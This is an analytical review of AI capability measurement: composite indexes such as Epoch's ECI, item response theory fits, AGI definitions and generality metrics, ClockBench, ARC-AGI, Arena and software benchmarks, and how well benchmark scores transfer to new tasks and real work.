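In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open-weight models on six benchmarks. They linked about 40% of the variation in scores to model size. They then compared several explanations of why models get particular questions right, testing each on held-back answers. An explanation based on a single general ability gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time.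 Adding a separate ability for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Six unrelated abilities also reached 95%, but accounted less well for the correlations between questions.

The general factor therefore seems to be real, at least as a pattern in the data, although the sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests because many entries are modified versions or combinations of a few original models. But an index that keeps only that factor loses useful information. Hardy and colleagues also found that performance can improve with model size on one benchmark while getting worse on another, which a single number can't show.

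A single ability can explain models' answers in some subjects of a benchmark much better than in others. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, looked at MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In high school psychology, the largest dimension accounted for 64% of the variation in the answers, almost thirteen times as much as the next. In abstract algebra, the largest dimension accounted for 26%, less than twice as much as the next. They treat these figures as exploratory, partly because their two data sources had tested the models in different ways.

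### Why abilities rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that developers must improve separately. These abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers can afford to work on them all.

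Benchmark scores may be correlated because they reflect a common underlying ability, or because developers work on many tested abilities at once. The scores would look much the same either way. If a common ability explains the correlations, leaving something out of a dashboard does little harm. If developers' choices explain them, an ability that nobody tests may get no attention and could stand still while the index climbs, which would make AI look stronger than it is. The correlations can't settle which explanation is true, so they are weaker support for a single number than they first appear.

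Epoch's analysis found slight evidence for the contingent view. The largest pattern in the scores was general capability, which accounted for about half of the variation. The next largest, which was only borderline significant, combined strength at using computers and completing office tasks with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, which evidently hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch filled in missing results using those of similar models, which may have made the patterns look tidier than they are.

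Training methods give another reason to doubt that all capabilities improve together. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is easiest to use on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* therefore cautions that the faster progress it found may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. It suggests repeating the analysis with more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics.

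### Qualities that no input measures

No statistical method can recover a quality that none of the tests measure. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience, and reported that the systems struggle to do so. If earlier benchmarks didn't depend on that kind of learning, a model could have been very bad at it without scoring any lower on the ECI. Epoch has since added EBR-bench to the index, but as one of 59 inputs.

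Epoch AI says the general index also contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and it brought in 34 more to build a separate cybersecurity index. A model could become much better at finding software flaws while its general ECI hardly changed.

The ECI needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out Elo-style ratings such as those from WebDev Arena. Ho and colleagues note that speed and price are also left out, although both affect how capable a model seems to its users.

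### How stable the estimates are

An obvious response is to report several numbers instead of one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, addresses the difficulty of putting people and AI on the same scale. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the reverse, so no single ranking can fit both. The lab's index uses four scales, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering. It predicted held-out scores far better than a version with one scale. The best models scored above every group of people on science, including experts, but experts still led on the puzzles.

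The extra detail makes the results less certain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs produced different sets of four scales. The runs produced consistent scales only after the researchers assumed, for instance, that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new models tend to improve on their predecessors. Even then, the best models scored above the average person on fluid intelligence in six of the ten runs and below in the other four.

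Several other studies from 2026 found similar problems with applying item response theory to individual questions. Exams for people typically have thousands of test-takers, whereas AI benchmarks have many questions and few models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. They found that traditional estimation methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, and that faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

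*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a failed attempt to estimate both a slope and a difficulty for each test item. The study had 15 models, while the usual recommendation is at least 200 test-takers. The program had not reached a stable solution after 333 rounds, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. A simpler version of the analysis without separate slopes worked.

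Slopes seem to be less reliable more generally. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, where a safe response counts as correct. The 25 questions that seemed to separate models most sharply kept only 28% and 38% of their fitted slopes, respectively, when the researchers checked them across random splits of the data. Adding assumptions that discourage extreme values raised this to 68% and 76%. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated versions of the same tests, using just over 100 models for each. Difficulty estimates were the most consistent across languages, and slopes were the least.

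This is a problem for the ECI because its slopes help determine how much each benchmark counts. The index is less exposed than these examples, though, because it uses one average per benchmark, which gives it several times as many models as benchmarks, and because its Bayesian fit discourages extreme slopes. Its estimates are probably least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, which do the most to separate the current leaders. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so most of the results lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimated how difficult the benchmarks are.

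The size of each step on the scale is uncertain for a different reason. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. A check in the original paper supports the objection. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, it fitted the scores about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. On the straight line, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%, but on the S-shaped curve it takes exactly twice the gain. A claim that AI progress has sped up or slowed down by some factor therefore depends partly on which curve the researchers chose.

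## How general a system is

A general system can do many different kinds of task, and does them about equally well. Its range and evenness can both change while its average score stays the same, so a single scale like the ECI's doesn't measure generality. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues made this distinction in their Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence) framework, which separates depth, meaning performance on particular tasks, from breadth.

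Having many tests doesn't establish generality either, because they may all come from a few fields. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to be the world's best measure of "general agentic capabilities". The benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, but leaves out government, real estate and insurance because Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from elsewhere. That may be a sensible choice for an investor, but a top score would be no evidence that a model could handle an insurance claim.

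*AI Evaluation* (2014) treats general intelligence as an ability that covers all cognitive tasks. People are bad at many of those, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads, so a general system doesn't have to resemble a person. Because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks, anyone who wants to measure generality has to choose a substitute for that list.

### Success at each level of difficulty

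In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a generality metric that arranges tasks by difficulty instead of by subject. They reasoned that no system with limited resources can do everything, so a general system is one that succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty. They plot a system's success rate against difficulty. The area under the curve represents its capability, and a sharper drop from success to failure means greater generality.

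Suppose a test has ten tasks at each of ten difficulty levels. One system solves every task in the five easiest levels and none above them. Another solves five tasks at every level. Both solve fifty tasks, so they have the same capability, but the first is as general as a system of that capability can be. The second fails easy tasks while solving some of the hardest, as a specialist would.

This metric needs no comparison with other systems, whereas a model's ECI can shift when Epoch adds results for different models. However, it depends heavily on how researchers judge difficulty. Most people find reading a clock easier than solving an Olympiad problem, so a model that can solve the problem but can't read the clock has an odd gap by human standards. If researchers ranked tasks by how hard they are for AI models, reading a clock might rank as harder, and the same model would look more general.

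### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to ten percentage points to an AI's total score.

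| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

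The total score more than doubled, but three abilities didn't improve at all. One was storing memories, which means learning something new and keeping it, such as the name of a person the model met the day before. Another was retrieving knowledge the model already has, where both models lost points for making things up.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for people to grade by hand, and they accept that two graders may reach different totals. They also leave out physical skills, because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the human taxonomy has sixteen broad abilities, and their ten-item list drops six physical or sensory ones. A system with no sense of touch could therefore get a perfect score.

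*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this kind of definition with a clear reference group, the well-educated adult. It also points out that a system has to match that adult across the whole profile, so an uneven system doesn't qualify, whatever its total score. GPT-5's 57% is a count of points. It doesn't mean GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI, since the missing points may be much harder to get than those it has.

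### Penalising an uneven profile

Adding up ten equally weighted scores amounts to taking an arithmetic mean, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves. A model could score 90% with no long-term memory storage at all, and they think this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of generalised means:

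M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the ability scores, and a lower p means a harsher penalty for unevenness. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

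| Ability scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70 | 52 | 30 | 10 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The uneven model wins on the arithmetic mean and loses on everything else.

A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, yet Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for it, because the calculation replaces any zero with one millionth of full marks. The result depends heavily on the replacement value. Using 1% would give about 39, and using a trillionth would give about 4.

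Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1 to avoid relying on a single value of p. GPT-4 then scores 7%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 27%, and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with 58%. Fourati used an earlier total for GPT-5. By the same method, the model with amnesia, which has nine perfect scores and one zero, would score about 38%.

Whether 38% or 90% describes that model better depends on its job. Suppose a job has four stages that each need a different ability, and a model's scores are its independent chances of completing each stage. A model with scores of 90, 90, 90 and 10 finishes the job 7% of the time, while a model with 70 in everything has the same average but finishes 24% of the time. A heavy penalty for unevenness is right in this case. But if a person can reliably take over the stage the first model is bad at, that model succeeds 73% of the time and the even model,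 with the same help, only 34%, so no single value of p suits both situations.

The penalty also gives whoever chooses the tests a lot of influence over the ranking. Fourati applied the method to 17 benchmark scores that Google had published for four models. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 against 42.3). The reversal comes from one test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads on both means, whereas removing any single test would leave the ranking by arithmetic mean unchanged.

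Fourati's outside evidence for GPT-5's stricter score of 24% is weak. GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, roughly 10% and 18%, are closer to 24% than to the less strict 58%, but percentages from unrelated tests can easily be close by coincidence.

In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) proposes rating systems by level instead of by mean score. A system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family of abilities passes a threshold, and it must still pass when the tests change slightly. A strong result therefore can't make up for a failing one, although someone still has to choose the families and thresholds. Chojecki doesn't apply the theory to any actual model.

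### Profiles that predict results

Another option is to keep the whole profile and check whether it predicts anything. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did this with ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels"), published in *Nature* in 2026. They chose 18 abilities in advance, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. Each ability has a rubric for rating how much of it a question demands. For example, a chemistry question might demand a lot of scientific knowledge and very little reasoning.

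The researchers then measure how often a model succeeds at each level of demand, which gives its profile. They predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly by comparing the question's demands with that profile.

The ADeLe Team reports results for 15 language models. As in Hardy and colleagues' analysis, the measure is how often a right answer had a higher predicted chance of success than a wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The average across the models was 0.82 for new questions from tasks already in the data and 0.80 for entirely new tasks, where scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. The small drop is encouraging because a measure of generality is most useful if it extends to tasks nobody has tested yet.

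These figures don't measure how much the 18 abilities improve on a single difficulty rating, although the team describes the improvement as substantial. The models are also old. The team first released the work in March 2025 and acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. This first version covers only language models, so it leaves open how well profiles predict success with video or robots.

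The ratings are useful even without the predictions because they show which abilities a benchmark requires. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were said to measure with those they did measure. Nine had no overlap, and the highest overlap was 40%. An index could include all 14 and still cover a much narrower range of abilities than their descriptions suggest.

### Olympiad medals and clocks

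Stanford HAI contrasts an Olympiad gold medal with the best ClockBench score, which was about 50%, against 90% for people. The two results came from different models, so the contrast is about AI as a field. A fairer comparison uses one model. Claude Opus 4.6 topped the AI Index's Arena ranking but read only 8.9% of ClockBench's clocks correctly, the lowest score of the fifteen models shown.

The models' mistakes were also larger than people's. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

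When ClockBench appeared in September 2025, the best model scored 13.3%. A year later, Illingworth (2026) reported in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* that GPT-5.6 Sol Max had reached 66.7%. The gap between the best model and people had shrunk from about 76 percentage points to 24. Illingworth argues that this happened because clock reading was made into a benchmark. Each question has a right answer, and developers can generate as many labelled examples as they like.

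Practice may not explain all of the rise, and general improvements in vision may account for some of it. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, Alek Safar, who created the benchmark, keeps the full dataset private. Models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers. Stanford HAI describes work in which Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models got better at familiar styles, but not at real photographs or clocks with unusual features.

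Drawing clocks is a separate weakness. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 20 current image generators for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in 34% of the images, which would mean about 70% of individual clocks were right if errors on the three were independent. When the request didn't mention a time, 67% of the images from the wider set of 52 models showed every clock at 10:10, the usual time in watch advertisements. Adding a drawn example of the correct dial raised the current models' success rate to 75%.

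Other visual tasks give mixed results. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a question about whether two more books would fit on a library shelf shown in a photograph. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all wrongly answered no on each of three attempts. Elorian chose which examples to publish, so they don't show how often the models fail. On Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, where agents draw floor plans from photographs of apartments, Gemini 4 Carbon ties with people at 0.586 out of 1. A profile with one score for vision would average such results together and lose detail, as a single total does.

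### Which way dashboards err

Dashboards are likely to overstate generality where all the models share a weakness. The ADeLe Team points out that statistical searches for underlying abilities depend on differences between models. If every model lacks an ability, the scores don't vary and the analysis can't find it. It could easily miss long-term memory storage, for example, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

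Stanford HAI's results for Video-MMMU, a set of questions about educational videos, are the best evidence that a model can score well but learn poorly. Human experts improved by 33.1 percentage points after watching the videos. The model that improved most, GPT-4o, gained 15.6 points, and about a third of the models got worse. Keye-VL-1.5-8B would rank first on a leaderboard of overall accuracy, at 66%, but it gained nothing from watching. But most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may learn more.

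Whether models need human-like memory is also debatable. Developers can instead give them very long documents or let them search for information. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. But someone who relies on a notebook can still do most jobs, and an employer may not care where the information is stored. Hendrycks and colleagues' practical objection is stronger. Long documents take a lot of computation to process, and relying on them fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

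Some newer tests directly examine whether a system can learn from practice. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a model controls a simulated robot and practises each task five times. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote, then attempts the task in ten new scenes. Good results would suggest that notes can substitute for memory over a short period, but not over months in a job.

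Dashboards can also understate generality. The best example is still Veo 3, which can solve mazes without having been trained to do so. The usual tests of video generators would have missed this ability.

Lists of human abilities also give no credit for going beyond human level. GPT-5 has all ten points for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, so further improvement in mathematics can't raise its total. Reading speed is worth one point however fast a model reads. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit because they wanted to define human-level AI, but it makes their total a poor guide to how much a system can do.

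The evidence that dashboards overstate how general a system is is stronger than the evidence that they understate it, at least for learning and memory. This is partly because abilities that models lack are easier to find. Researchers can check models against a list of things people can do, but they have no similar list of things that models might be able to do and people can't.

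## Whether test skill transfers to new tasks and real work

A company that looks up a model's score on a software repair test usually wants to know whether the model could repair the company's own software, which wasn't on the test. Skill transfers when it carries over from tasks a system has practised or been tested on to different tasks.

Transfer can mean doing well on fresh questions of the same kind, such as another algebra problem with new numbers, on a new kind of task, such as a game whose rules the player has to discover, or on real work, where the instructions are vague and nobody has written an answer key. A model that solves fresh algebra problems may still do very badly at the game, and neither result helps much in predicting how it would do in an accounts department.

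Each kind of dashboard could detect some of this in principle:

| Dashboard | Fresh questions of the same kind | New kinds of task | Real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Yes, if it gives one model's scores on old and new versions of a test | Rarely, because its results come from many different models | In places, such as counts of driverless taxi rides |
| Composite index | Yes, for tests with secret or newly written questions | Partly, by comparing a model's score on a new test with the score its other results predict | Only as far as its tests resemble work |
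| Preference leaderboard | Yes, because visitors keep writing new requests | Hardly, since most visitors want ordinary chat | Partly: many requests are real, but people vote before they have used the answer |
| Single-measure tracker | Yes, if the tasks stay secret | No, since the tasks come from a few fields | Only alongside a separate study of people at work |

### Fresh questions and memorised answers

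Contamination, when a model has seen test problems in training, is the simplest reason a skill fails to carry over to new tasks. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes a well-known test in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published after that date. The later problems were no harder, so GPT-4 had probably seen the earlier ones in training.

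Another study, GSM-Symbolic, turned school mathematics questions into templates. Models' scores varied when only the numbers changed, and adding one irrelevant clause lowered them by up to 65%. This drop is weaker evidence of memorisation than the variation is, because a distraction can make a question harder even for someone who has never seen it.

Readers can rarely check whether a model's training data overlaps with the test. Roig cites an October 2024 analysis in which only 9 of 30 prominent models came with any information about this overlap. All of this evidence concerns older models, and some evidence points the other way. The ADeLe profiles predicted models' results on entirely new tasks almost as well as on new questions from familiar tasks. Still, where contamination occurs, it makes a model look stronger than it is.

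### Practising for Arena

Memorised answers help little on Arena, where visitors write new requests every day, but a developer can still learn what visitors like. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They concluded that a few large companies had the advantages of private testing and more data.

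Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions in one month. How much a developer gains by releasing the best of many versions depends on why their scores differ. Suppose a company enters 20 identical copies of a model, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be about 9 points too high. For luck alone to add 100 points, the standard deviation would have to be about 54.

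*Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal of the paper, makes this objection. It attributes a claimed 100-point gain from 20 versions entirely to the spread Singh and colleagues assumed, and reports negligible differences in a simulation with 50 identical versions.

The objection is sound for identical copies, but a developer's versions may differ, with some giving longer answers and others friendlier ones. If visitors really prefer one version, its advantage will persist as new votes come in. The model has then improved at what Arena measures, possibly without getting better at anything else.

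Arena's reply mostly addresses luck. Arena argued that the bias from picking a winner disappears quickly as new votes arrive. It promised to state openly that all developers may test several versions and, if a developer had tested more than ten at once, to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Arena had earlier stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison found that earlier response disappointing, because a company that can quietly drop dozens of weaker versions has a strong incentive to game the ranking.

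The data advantage is easier to measure. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% combined. To test the effect of this data, they trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena-style requests. This is strong evidence that training on Arena data improves performance on similar requests. Showing that the improvement is limited to such requests would also require the same models' scores on unrelated tests.

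Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and Arena was defending its own leaderboard. The records end in April 2025, and Arena has changed its methods since then.

### Learning an unfamiliar task

In the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, AI researcher François Chollet argues that a high level of skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any single task by adding training data or building in the relevant knowledge. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If two players master a new game and reach the same score, one after ten attempts and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

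Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-1, uses coloured-grid puzzles. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising earlier answers shouldn't help. The Decoder reports Chollet as saying that models as large as GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%, while people consistently scored above 95%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle, up from 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1.

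The newest version replaces puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions and no stated goal. They have to explore, discover how the game responds, decide what would count as winning and then plan how to get there. For a player who needs at least as many moves as people do, the score on each level is:

level score = (human moves ÷ player's moves)²

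If people need 10 moves and a model needs 20, the model scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count more than early ones.

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, so a typical person might well fail some of them.

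When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later managed 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists mistaking a new game for a familiar one among the models' common failures, which is close to what Chollet would have predicted. Scores then rose extremely fast, as these entries from ARC Prize's *Results* show:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
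|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100% |

Scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were a poor guide to scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored almost nine points lower than GPT-5.6 on the puzzles but about 65 points higher on the games. A dashboard that included only the puzzles would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for anyone who needed an agent to find its way in unfamiliar surroundings.

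Some of the differences may come from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the same 55 games. With a standard harness, which kept only the notes the model chose to write, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and cost $26,098. With OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. Anyone who saw only the standard result would have greatly underestimated the model.

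People were far cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. But Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. It considers Astra a major advance but doesn't call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. It is considering open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves for its next benchmark.

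### Training for the ARC format

The main objection to reading these scores as evidence of intelligence is that developers can train for ARC too. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, and 87.5% with much more computing, after training on ARC data. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* acknowledges that the organization had not tested a version without that training, so how much the training contributed was unknown.

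Developers can train a model for a test even if its puzzles are secret. They can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones, millions of times over. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, perhaps unintentionally. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code.

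ARC-AGI-3 has better defences. Its 110 private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, and help designed for one game often fails on another. A custom harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a custom system, Tycho, that scored 100% on the public games for $2,986. ARC Prize warns against treating such results as progress towards AGI.

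But a company could still generate many new games in the same style and train on those. The score counts only moves made during the test. Chollet's definition also accounts for earlier practice, and outsiders can't see how much of that a model has had. The late 2026 results are good evidence that models can handle new games of this kind, but weaker evidence about tasks that look nothing like ARC.

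### From simulated tasks to household robots

Stanford HAI contrasts two robot scores, 89.4% on RLBench and 12% on household activities. Both come from simulators, so they don't measure transfer to a physical home. They don't cleanly measure transfer between simulated tasks either, because the household activities are longer. As an illustration, a job with 19 independent steps, each with an 89.4% chance of success, would succeed about 12% of the time. The whole drop could therefore come from length, with no loss of skill on any single step. To measure transfer to a physical home, researchers would need to run the same control program on the same chore in a simulated kitchen and a physical one.

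### Office tasks and a composite index

Roig's study tested whether general scores predict performance on routine office tasks, such as finding figures in spreadsheets and databases. Its benchmark has 19 question templates, and a program fills each one with random values 30 times, so a model never sees the same test twice. Most models took the whole test eight times. Roig compared the results with version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and concluded that the index was an unreliable predictor of performance on these tasks.

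The published tables support a milder conclusion. Across the 24 models in both tables, the rank correlation is about 0.56, and the best and worst models on the index were also the best and worst on office tasks. Most of the disagreement comes from two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, which ranked near the bottom of the index and near the top on office tasks. Without them, the correlation is about 0.86. They still matter, because the index understated how good both were at office tasks, and a company using it might have rejected them.

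Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, the enterprise AI company that created the benchmark. The models date from 2024 and 2025, Haiku's index score was an estimate, and version 3.0 of the index contained different tests from the current version. The office tasks are also tests, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the models were useful in an office.

In one of the study's database tasks, Roig gave a column a clearer name and told the models to look up the database's structure first. The average score rose from 19.6 to 29.3 out of 30. Similar hints on a harder task made the best model perform worse. A company's choice of wording may therefore matter as much as its choice of model, and it can't learn from a leaderboard how well its own instructions will work.

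### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Software allows a more direct check, because open-source projects have maintainers who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026) had maintainers judge AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, a model that scores 60% would produce an acceptable repair only about 30% of the time.

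The repairs came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do. The test score overstated how useful their first attempts were. Because the maintainers judged only those attempts, their verdict may understate how useful the agents would have been when working with people who could ask for revisions.

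*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to test whether maintainers would accept a model's code. More than 20 open-source developers built the current version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), and spent over 40 hours on each task. They wrote detailed criteria for code from projects they maintain, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The requests leave many requirements unstated. For instance, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program, the model should also find and fix the same bug in a similar part.

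Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5% when the benchmark came out in October. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These figures include partial credit for quality, so they aren't the percentage of changes that maintainers would accept. The maintainers also write their criteria in advance, so the score is a prediction of their decision.

Even AI-written code that a maintainer would accept may not save time. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when allowed to use it. AI tools have changed so much since then that the figure is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a follow-up later that year, and its results suggested a speed-up,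 but many developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the follow-up probably underestimated the benefit.

### What a measure of transfer would hold constant

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. The robot figures come from different systems and tasks of different lengths, and Astra's two ARC scores come from different harnesses. A clean measure would keep the model, its tools, its budget and the scoring rule the same, and change only how familiar the tasks are. The new tasks would also have to be as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange because a task's difficulty depends partly on its familiarity.

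One way round this is to compare a model that has had extra practice with one that hasn't, and see whether the first loses more when the test changes:

loss linked to practice = drop in the practised model's score − drop in the other model's score

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, ranked third of eight models on FrontierCode 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0. Its score fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. SWE-2's larger drop suggests that Cognition had trained it too narrowly.

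But Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that the company built SWE-2 by further training another model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, a drop of 26.5 points compared with SWE-2's 26.1, so the benefit of Cognition's training carried over almost exactly. The benefit also carried over on Terminal-Bench, where SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 4.5 points on version 2.1 and by 5.8 points on the much harder version 4.

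The comparison can't show why both models' scores fell so much further than Claude's. Kimi K3 may already have had narrow training, or the older tests may have been too easy to reveal the difference. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-2 scored 92.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4%, but on version 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable scored 55.8%.

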